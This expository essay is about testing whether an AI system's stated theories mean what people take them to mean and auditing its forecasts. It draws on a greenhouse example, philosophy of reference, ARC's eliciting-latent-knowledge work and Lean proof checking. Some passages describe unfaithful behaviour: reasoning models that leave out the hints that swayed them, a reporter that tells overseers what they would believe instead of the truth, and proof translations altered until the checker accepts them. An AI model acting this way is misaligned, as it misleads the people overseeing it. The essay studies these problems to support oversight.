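An easy way to check the scorer is to have it score paraphrases. "Trays with salty compost wilt" should get about the same likelihood as H3, and a large difference would show that the scorer is reacting to the wording. But if the network adds the condition about light to every version, ordinary paraphrases will all get the same inflated score. A better test is a paraphrase that explicitly rules out the suspected condition. "Salted trays wilt, in shade as well as in light" makes the same claim as H3, so it should get the same likelihood, but the network that misreads H3 would give it one 81 times lower. To write this test, someone has to suspect that the network is adding a condition about light, though a language model could suggest many such conditions to try.

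Swapping in an irrelevant sentence tests whether the hypothesis affects the network's predictions. If the grower replaces H3 with "the library closes at noon" and the network predicts the trays equally well, it must be relying on its own knowledge of plants. Every hypothesis would then get about the same likelihood, so the posterior would roughly equal the prior, and the shortest sentence would rank highest whether or not it was true. Scoring the data with no hypothesis gives a similar baseline, which Levy and colleagues used in WorldLLM. The network that misreads H3 would pass both tests, because H3 still affects its predictions.

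A second scorer can catch errors that only the first one makes. The grower should compare the two networks' results for each tray, since a single total doesn't show where they differ. Here the results would differ for the two salted, shaded trays, which would show the grower where the problem is. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two networks trained on similar text may share a misreading. A different kind of scorer, such as a program, is more likely to make different mistakes.

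People can also score a sample of cases by reading the hypothesis and a description of each tray, without seeing the outcome, and estimating the chance that the tray wilted. Only this check directly compares the network's interpretation with a human reader's. Its main weakness is that a random sample can miss the cases that matter. Four trays chosen at random from the twelve would include a salted, shaded one only 58 percent of the time. If a misreading affects one record in a hundred, people would need to score about 300 random records to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an example. It is more efficient to show them the cases where two scorers disagree, along with some random ones in case both scorers are wrong. If people disagree widely with each other, the hypothesis is probably too vague and needs rewriting before anyone relies on its scores.

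## Testing whether the system and its reader understand a sentence alike

A system can agree with its readers about every case on record and still understand a sentence differently. Suppose every tray in the grower's notes got either table salt or plain water. The grower calls a tray "salted" if it got table salt, while the system calls it "salted" if its compost conducts electricity well. Both definitions pick out the same trays because dissolved salt conducts electricity. Then tray 13 gets a heavy dose of potassium fertilizer, which also makes its compost conduct well. The system counts the tray as salted, but the grower doesn't because it contains no table salt.

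A careful check of the notes could reveal that the earlier network had misread "salted trays wilt", because its interpretation differed from its readers' on two of the trays. Here, checking the notes would reveal no difference, and the system's predictions might not reveal one either. Too much fertilizer also makes seedlings wilt, so the system may well be right about tray 13. But a grower who reads "salted trays wilt" would learn to avoid table salt and carry on overfeeding. The system's interpretation is also reasonable, since chemists call potassium nitrate a salt.

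### Quine, Kripke and Putnam

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist working out an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "rabbit part" would fit just as well, and pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at part of one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* distinguishes this argument about reference from Quine's argument that, for whole sentences, two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still disagree. If Quine is right, testers shouldn't expect to find the one correct translation of a system's words. This matters little to the grower, because the two readings of "salted" disagree about tray 13, while Quine's rival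 manuals agree about every possible observation. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* also argues that the indeterminacy is a matter of degree, and probably not a high one.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) is closer to the grower's problem. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has done before fits both rules. Stating the rule as "count the two piles together" doesn't rule out "quus", because the skeptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. So neither a long record of agreement nor a shared definition guarantees agreement about the next case. But the argument applies equally to two people, who nearly always agree about 68 +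 57, so it gives no special reason to distrust a machine. A reader who suspects that a system means "quus" can test this by asking it for the sum.

Hilary Putnam argued around 1980 that even a complete set of true sentences doesn't determine what its words refer to. Suppose tray 3 is salted and tray 4 is not. If "tray 3" instead refers to tray 4, "tray 4" refers to tray 3, and "salted" means "the other tray got salt", then "tray 3 is salted" is still true and "tray 4 is salted" is still false. A similar swap works for any number of objects and properties. Adding a sentence about what "salted" refers to doesn't help, because that sentence can be reinterpreted too. Critics reply that causal contact with the trays fixes the reference, whether or not any sentence describes that contact. A system's sentences can all be true without meaning what they seem to mean to the grower. But the grower can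 test for swapped names by putting a hand on tray 3 in front of a camera and asking which tray it is. A system that had swapped them would answer "tray 4".

### Translating a model's knowledge or imitating a person

Christiano, Cotra and Xu raise a similar problem about the inside of a neural network in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC, unrelated to the ARC puzzles). They start with a model trained to predict what cameras will show. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine, and the model might represent the tampering internally even though its predicted images didn't show it. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the example of a diamond in a vault, whose owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay there or someone will replace it with a fake.

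One approach is to train a second network, a reporter, to answer questions using the first network's internal state. People provide the correct answers for cases they can judge. Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- A direct translator finds whatever in the network's state corresponds to the diamond and reports on that.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the cameras would conclude and reports that instead.

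Both reporters give the same answers on training cases that people judge correctly. But if a thief leaves a convincing fake, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The network may represent the vault in terms that nobody has named, and a translator has to find something among them that corresponds to the diamond. Designing a reward that favors the translator is hard. One suggestion made when ARC offered prizes for ideas was to reward reporters whose answers depend on the network's internal state. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses that state as a random seed to choose among the possible worlds that fit the camera images, and then describes the world it chose. Its answers would depend on the state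 without describing what the state represents.

Putnam's argument leads to the further objection that even if training guaranteed a translator, it would still favor any translation that made people's answers true, and some such translation may always exist. Suppose a network has a million internal features, each active for a random half of all trays. About 244 of them would match the grower's record of "salted" on all twelve trays by chance. With forty trays, the expected number of chance matches falls to about one millionth, so more data soon rules out chance matches by single features. But a translator that can combine features in arbitrarily complicated ways can fit any list of answers.

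Penalizing complicated translations would exclude most of these. It might not exclude a reporter that predicts what the person would say and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true, because one general procedure of this kind covers every question. To rule out such a reporter, researchers need evidence about how the network uses its features, like that from the experiment that replaced Texas with California inside a language model. If a feature stands for the diamond, changing it should change the network's predictions about everything that depends on the diamond.

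### What holds a meaning in place

In the Scientist AI design, hidden variables have sentences as names from the start. The same Predictor uses them in explanations and answers questions about them, so there is no separate reporter. Bengio and colleagues argue that everything such a sentence helps to explain will fix its meaning, which they call semantic anchoring. For "tray 3 is salted", this might include paraphrases, a Spanish translation, the grower's note, an invoice for salt, a chemical test, and whatever follows from the sentence or contradicts it. Because the variable's name uses the same words people use to make the claim, one shared meaning is the simplest way to account for all of this. A network that gave the sentence a hidden meaning would need a longer description to specify it, and would have to predict better to make up for the extra length.

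This works well against readings like "quus". If the system's "salted" meant what the grower means until 2030 and the opposite afterward, the exception would lower that reading's prior, and no data from before 2030 could offset that penalty.

The argument is much weaker against the conductivity reading, which is a natural concept in its own right rather than an ordinary meaning with an exception added, and might even be simpler than the grower's. If it takes 10 bits less to describe, it starts about a thousand times as probable as the grower's, before any records distinguish the two. If each distinguishing record has a probability of 0.9 under the grower's reading and 0.1 under the other, it shifts the balance by 3.2 bits toward the grower's reading, so four such records would put that reading ahead. Text about soil and fertilizer probably contains far more than four, but there may be none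 for a specialized term in a new field.

A human simulator, which treats "X is true" as if it meant "experts would say that X", is even harder to rule out. A system could come to do this because "experts would say that X" often predicts what experts write better than X does, since experts repeat their mistakes. Measurements such as chemical tests can distinguish the two meanings because their results don't depend on what experts think. Where nobody can take a measurement, more paraphrases and translations of the experts' reports won't help, because they fit both meanings.

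Bengio and colleagues present adequate semantics as an assumption to test in any real system, and concede that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a statement refers to what people intend. Where the link between a statement and its intended meaning is weak, they want the Predictor to express uncertainty or decline to answer. That depends on the Predictor detecting that the statement has a second reading. They also say the design doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network might contain beliefs that it can't express as statements.

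In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member asked Bengio which part of the program might prove hard. Bengio said the meaning of these hidden variables might be a problem if it "somehow drifts into some other thing". Bengio has arguments that it shouldn't, but couldn't completely rule it out, and suggested comparing the meanings with those of an ordinary language model. This check would take few resources and could cover millions of statements, but people would still need to check some of the answers in case both networks misread a statement in the same way.

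### Defining a word and using it

People who can define a haiku can usually recognize one. Teachers rely on this when they test understanding with a few questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also holds for language models. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, produce their own, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

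In a separate test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept, and later judged whether it was an example. The table shows results for four of the models. The first three columns include only concepts the model had defined correctly.

| Model | Wrong classifications | Wrong examples | Wrong edits | Disagreed with its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
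| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% | 2% |

(Mancoridis and colleagues report the first and last columns on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing. The table halves those figures to give the share of wrong answers.)

DeepSeek-R1's answers almost never contradicted each other, yet it got more than half of the edits wrong. A system can use a word consistently without using it as people do, so testing for consistency alone isn't enough.

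These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably make far fewer mistakes. The study also didn't measure how often people who can define these concepts make the same errors. Mancoridis and colleagues chose examples they think such people would get right, but some were posts from an online forum that experts had labeled for psychological biases, and careful readers might well disagree about those. The study is good evidence that a correct definition doesn't establish shared meaning, but weaker evidence about how large the gap is today.

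### Can people predict the next answer?

Another way to test shared meaning is to see whether an explanation helps someone predict what the system will do next. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would expect it to give the same answer for starfish. If it says "no", the explanation has misled the reader.

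A wrong prediction has several possible causes. The model may have understood "aquatic animals" differently from the reader, or the explanation may have had nothing to do with the model's answer. The test therefore measures shared meaning and faithfulness together. A wrong prediction would point more clearly to a difference in meaning if the system demonstrably computed its answers from its stated hypotheses.

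Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two details. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of its answer to the first. The researchers measured what share of the possible gain in accuracy the explanations produced. For example, a rise from 80 to 86 percent is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 percent. The figures ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, even when those other models were stronger.

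Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

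People may benefit much less than these language models did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that may be due to chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Evidently, a fluent explanation can convince people that they understand a system without making them much better at predicting it. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that the next question also involved. People had to guess when the next question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't mentioned.

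Hong and Roth also had a language model make the same predictions, and its answers matched people's only about 60 percent of the time, which is not far above chance for yes-or-no questions. A test that uses language models in place of readers may therefore be a poor guide to how a person would understand a sentence.

Descriptions of a network's internal state don't yet fill the gap. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behavior from real conversations and found its causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 said in 26 of 30 attempts that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake once in 30 attempts. It had apparently relied on what the names suggest rather than on what the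 code does.

The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behavior. It did no better with any of three tools for reading the model's internal state than without them, including the English descriptions developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Those descriptions usually mentioned both the detail being edited and the behavior, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behavior.

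### What the words alone leave out

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, prove a limit on how well any listener can recover a speaker's meaning from an utterance without its context. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance has two parts:

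H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain even with the context, and the second is the amount that the context would resolve. If there are k possible meanings, the listener's probability p of choosing the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − h(p)) / log(k − 1)

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether the listener is right, which is at most one bit. No amount of training raises this ceiling, because the missing information isn't in the words.

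In one experiment, Cheng and Cotterell used about 905,000 lines of Mandarin television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and about 20 percent of these lines omit one. The task was to identify the stated or omitted pronoun from 12 options, and the highest achievable accuracy was calculated to be 93 or 94 percent. A simple method that copied the pronoun if there was one and otherwise guessed "I" got 85 percent. Networks trained on the internal states of six language models did little better. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that bigger ones might get closer to the maximum.

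The paper's title suggests a broader result than the paper proves. Its theorem shows that no listener, human or machine, can recover what a speaker left to the context. It doesn't rule out a system learning what "salted" means from text. The practical response is to write the context into the theory's sentences. "Seedlings wilt within two days if their compost contains more than 2 grams of table salt per liter" leaves much less to guess than "salted trays wilt". The Scientist AI's records of who said something, where and when serve the same purpose.

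### A test for shared meaning

Bengio and colleagues suggest testing a Predictor with minimal pairs, paraphrases, translations, contradictions and entailments. The grower could combine these with new cases and have several readers write down their own answers before seeing any of the system's.

1. **Minimal pairs.** Change one detail and see whether the answer changes when it should. "Tray 14 got table salt" and "tray 14 got potassium fertilizer" should lead to different answers about whether the tray is salted. So should "tray 14 is salted" and "a careless assistant wrote that tray 14 is salted", because the second leaves room for a mistake.
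2. **Translations.** Ask the same question in other languages, which works like the paraphrase check on a scorer. A bilingual reader has to confirm that the two words cover the same cases.
3. **Contradictions and entailments.** The probabilities of "tray 14 is salted" and "tray 14 is not salted" should add up to one. These purely logical checks are easy to automate, but a system with the conductivity reading would pass them. It would fail on "tray 14 is salted, and the only thing anyone added to it was potassium fertilizer", which the grower considers a contradiction and the system doesn't.
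4. **Separating cases.** List as many rival readings of the sentence as people and language models can think of, then look for cases where they disagree. If each case divides the remaining readings in half, four cases are enough to choose among sixteen. Tray 13 is a case of this kind, and the grower can create one whenever the notes don't contain any.

If half the readers call the fertilized tray salted, the sentence needs rewriting, whatever the system answered. Retraining can change how the system uses words, so the grower should repeat the whole test each time the system is retrained.

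Suppose the system and the readers agree on all 30 separating cases in a test. If they disagreed on an average of one such case in ten, they would agree on all 30 only about 4 percent of the time. But this applies only to cases like the ones tested. A rival reading that nobody thought of may differ from the readers' only in cases the test left out.

The human simulator would also pass, because readers can include only cases they can judge. The grower can make the test harder by hiding something from the readers. For example, the grower could secretly salt a tray, record it as unsalted, and give the system readings from a salt sensor that the readers never see. A system that reports on the tray will answer "salted", while one that reports what readers would conclude will answer "unsalted". This catches a system that imitates the readers but not one that imitates the grower, because the grower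 can't set up a case that would fool the grower too.

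## Auditing a system through its stated theories

Suppose the grower's system has passed a test like this, so it and its readers use "salted" in the same way. The grower can now audit the system, for example by examining its earlier forecast that a new tray has a 0.66 chance of wilting. That forecast combined a 0.7 probability that "the compost in this tray is salty" with a 0.9 chance of wilting if it is and 0.1 if it isn't.

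### Checking one forecast

An audit begins with choosing which predictions to check. If the grower replaces the compost in any tray with more than an even chance of wilting, a forecast of 0.66 deserves more attention than one of 0.97, because a smaller error would lead to the wrong decision. Forecasts about expensive plants also deserve more attention. It also helps to check some forecasts at random, since a system can be wrong where nobody expects it. Comparing old forecasts with what happened can show that the system is overconfident, but not which of its hypotheses causes the overconfidence.

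Next, the grower obtains the hypotheses the system recorded when it made the forecast, because an explanation written later, on request, may come from a separate calculation. This step can reveal that the forecast has no recorded hypothesis behind it, or that the hypotheses have an obvious gap. Here they don't mention shade, which should puzzle a grower who has seen salted trays stay upright in the shade.

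The grower then checks each claim against evidence, which can catch false statements and badly judged probabilities. A chemical test might find no salt, in which case 0.7 was much too high. The grower checks the 0.9 against notes on six salted trays, only four of which wilted. Those four were in the light, and the other two were in the shade. So 0.9 is reasonable for a salty tray in the light but far too high for one in the shade.

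The conclusion also has to follow from the claims. Here it does, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 is 0.66. If the system had displayed 0.80, it would have either miscalculated or used information it didn't state.

Finally, the grower changes a hypothesis by telling the system that the compost contains no salt. The forecast should then fall to 0.1. If it hardly moves, the statement about salt didn't produce the forecast. The earlier checks can miss this, because a true statement and plausible numbers can give 0.66 even if the forecast came from something else, such as the greenhouse temperature. The grower should also change something that the explanation doesn't mention, such as who supplied the tray. If that moves the forecast, the explanation left out an influence.

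### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not be a reliable record of their hypotheses. Researchers have tested this by asking a model the same question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In some of the best-known tests, from 2025, reasoning models omitted the hint more often than they mentioned it.

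Later tests suggested that this depends on how hard the hint is to use. A model can defer to a professor without mentioning it, but if it has to decode the hint in several steps, it usually works through them in its written reasoning. The text is therefore more informative about long calculations than about simple biases. Finding a suspicious influence there is important, but an auditor who finds none hasn't ruled much out. Newer models still have related problems. For example, GPT-5.2's stated principle about not taking active measures didn't predict what it did when researchers swapped the men and the women.

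The Scientist AI is meant to calculate its answers from its stated hypotheses, but Bengio and colleagues also allow the Predictor to answer directly, without the Explainer. An auditor needs to know which method produced a given answer, because statements that the Explainer supplies after a direct answer had no part in producing it.

### Do clear theories help their readers?

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard for machine learning called ultra-strong. A system meets it only if people who learn its hypothesis do better at the task than people who study the data alone. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested this with logic programs in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018). They measured comprehension by giving people a short program and asking questions about it, much like a school reading test. One sample program was the grandparent definition shown earlier, with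 `p` in place of `grandparent` and `p1` in place of `inv`, plus the facts that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. The question was whether `p(john,harry)` is true. It is, because John is Harry's grandfather.

How well people understood a program depended on its complexity and on whether it contained predicates without meaningful names, such as `p1`. In a second experiment, people couldn't learn a relational concept from examples, but they could apply it correctly once they had the definition Metagol had learned. This is good evidence that a readable rule can teach people something they would otherwise miss. But a person can apply a rule correctly without being able to tell whether it is true.

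A correct rule can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). They recruited 90 people online and compared 58 who had middling initial scores. All 58 saw training examples with the correct answers, and half also saw explanations based on rules that a program had learned.

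The explanations made no clear difference when the player could win in one move. They improved people's choices when a win took two moves (p = 0.028) and worsened them when it took three (p = 0.005), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The two-move rule is to create two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none. The three-move rule adds an earlier threat and the opponent's reply to it. Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of this longer rule. They suggest that an explanation helps only if it is short enough to learn and applying it is easier than working out the answer directly.

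The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. With three kinds of position to compare, a stricter significance threshold of about 0.017 would be appropriate, and only the harmful effect meets it. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because many of the adults already played well.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports a study of whether language models could write the explanations. Three groups of people tried to learn a strategy for choosing informative examples. One group worked alone, one had automatically generated explanations, and one had short explanations written by experts. The study concludes that the generated explanations are not yet good enough to teach people the strategy.

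### Do readers notice mistakes?

The experiments most relevant to an audit are those in which the model is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw the model's predictions along with its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions without the formula. In some versions the formula used eight features instead of two.

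People who saw the two-feature formula were best at working out what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula, although most would have done better by accepting the predictions.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. The table compares how far people moved away from the model's price for this apartment, depending on whether they saw the formula.

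| Experiment | People | Design | People who saw the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Corrected the price less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Corrected the price less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | 397 | People didn't have to guess the model's prediction first | Corrected the price less |
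| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

Anyone looking at the formula could have seen that it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. Guessing the model's prediction first may also have drawn people's own estimates toward it.

These results suggest that displaying a theory may not be enough to bring its errors to light, but they are less discouraging for audits. The participants were members of the public who earned between $1 and $2.50 for estimating prices, and their job wasn't to find faults in the model. The researchers did look for faults, and found this one by reading how much weight the formula gave to bathrooms. They then designed an apartment to exploit it. They acknowledge that this would have been harder with a hidden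 formula.

The experiments also suggest two precautions that take little effort. Auditors can write down their own answers before they see the system's theory, and software can warn them when a case is unusual. The researchers recommend testing both further because the experiments covered only one kind of model and one task.

### Thousands of statements

The grower had one statement to check, but a Scientist AI might average over a huge number of theories. Suppose the 0.66 is an equally weighted average of 1,000 theories. Removing any one changes the answer by less than 0.001, so an auditor who tested them one at a time would conclude that none of them matters. But suppose 700 of the theories include "the compost is salty" and predict wilting with probability 0.9, while the other 300 predict it with probability 0.1. Ruling out that statement lowers the answer from 0.66 to 0.1.

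It therefore makes more sense to audit the statements that theories share. Software can rank them by how much the answer would change if each were false, and people can start at the top. This can miss statements when either of two is enough to support the same conclusion. If salty compost and salty tap water would each wilt the plants in the tray, removing either statement may barely change the forecast. To catch this, the auditor would have to test removing statements in pairs, and 1,000 statements form 499,500 pairs.

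Checking a random sample of statements helps to estimate how many are false, but it can miss the errors that matter. If a sample of 300 statements out of 10,000 contains no errors, about 100 false ones could still remain, and the forecast may depend on one of them.

Averaging can also make it harder to check that a conclusion follows. Bengio and colleagues have the Predictor average over a few random draws instead of every possibility. With ten draws in the grower's example, the result would typically differ from 0.66 by about 0.12. An auditor who repeated the calculation and got 0.58 couldn't tell whether the first answer contained an error. If the system stored its draws, the auditor could reproduce the number exactly.

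Carter also worries that useful discoveries will get lost in more AI-generated output than any human institution can process. Auditors will probably need software to help them decide what to read. But anything that selects statements for auditors to check can also hide errors from them, so they should still pick some statements at random.

### Asking for more detail

The Scientist AI proposal would let users question any part of a justification, which could also reduce how much they have to read. An explanation begins as a summary, and a person or another AI asks for more detail only where it seems necessary. Bengio and colleagues compare this to how scientists question each other's claims in peer review.

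The grower might ask why the system gave "the compost is salty" a probability of 0.7. The system might answer that the compost came from the March delivery and that two other trays filled from that delivery tested salty. The grower could then question either claim. If every claim rests on three others, there are 59,049 claims ten levels down. Following a single path takes only ten questions, but it is hard to choose the right path. A second AI could point to the weakest claim at each level, which would save a lot of work if it were good at finding errors and reported them honestly.

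The questions in an audit have to end somewhere. Philosophers have known since antiquity that a chain of reasons must go on forever, return to where it started, or stop at something with no further reason. Software can detect circular reasoning fairly easily when the wording repeats, but less easily when it is paraphrased.

The best place to stop is a recorded observation, such as a laboratory result. The system treats it as certain, but the grower can call the laboratory or repeat the test. Many chains will instead stop at one of the Predictor's direct estimates, because every new reason comes with new estimates.

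At that point, the auditor can switch from asking for reasons to checking the network's record. Suppose the Predictor gave 200 separate statements a probability of 0.7, and people later found out whether each was true. About 140 should be true. Fewer than 127 or more than 153 would suggest that its estimates are poorly calibrated. A good record is a reason to trust the Predictor on similar questions, but it can't show that this particular 0.7 is right. It also doesn't help much with questions whose answers nobody ever learns.

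### When a machine checks the steps

Bengio and colleagues compare the statements behind an answer to a sketch of a mathematical proof. In mathematics, software can now fill in such a sketch and check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Writing one used to take enormous effort. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years.

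Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a much larger project that took 24 days. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. The Lean version has 43.1 million lines. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the Lean version follows the original proof and that Lean's kernel, its core proof-checking program, checked every logical step.

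The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to prove that the list is complete. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the theorem's 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it another way.

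The false assertion had been in print for 40 years, in a proof written for specialists to read and check. Publishing a readable argument lets people find its errors, but somebody still has to do the checking. An auditor also shouldn't reject a conclusion just because one supporting statement turns out to be false, since the conclusion may have other support, as this one did.

### What people still have to read

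Nobody needs to read 43.1 million lines to trust the steps, but people do have to check that Lean proved the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short example of how this can go wrong:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This statement is false, though it resembles Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as properly written but would reject any attempted proof.

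The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, or roughly one line for every 7,700 in the proof. People have far less to read as a result, but they may not have read all of it. Most of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list, aren't yet in Lean's human-checked library, so their definitions come from an AI-generated library. The Xena post says that, as of November 2026, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions carefully. The post argues that the strongest evidence for the definitions is that the proof worked.

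A proof that Lean accepts is good evidence against some mistakes in the definitions. If a definition accidentally left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would not accept any proof of it. But an overly broad definition makes the theorem easier to prove. If "sporadic group" accidentally meant "any finite simple group", the theorem would be true but almost trivial.

The formal statement may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code stated the main theorem.

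The written proof can differ from the formal one too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the written argument may still contain a mistake. The same problem arises when a correct forecast comes with an unfaithful explanation. In both cases the answer is right, but the text people read isn't what established it.

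Proof-checking software can also have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that let Lean accept a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. A slightly outdated version of an independent checker accepted the same file because of a different bug. Lean's developers fixed the Lean bug within an hour of receiving a report that isolated it. Using two checkers is still sensible, since both had to fail for the false proof to get through.

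The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* recommends some simpler checks: confirming that the whole project compiles, that Lean actually checks the file containing the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Even these can require a lot of memory. When Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 500 gigabytes.

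An auditor of scientific theories can divide the work the same way. Software can check that a prediction follows from a set of rules or that an average is correct, while people concentrate on the definitions and premises. But checking premises is a much larger part of the work in science. A mathematical proof starts from a few agreed axioms, whereas a theory of the greenhouse needs new facts about every tray, such as whether the compost is salty, and a proof checker can't establish those facts. Software that checked only the steps would also have accepted the 0.66 for a tray in the shade.
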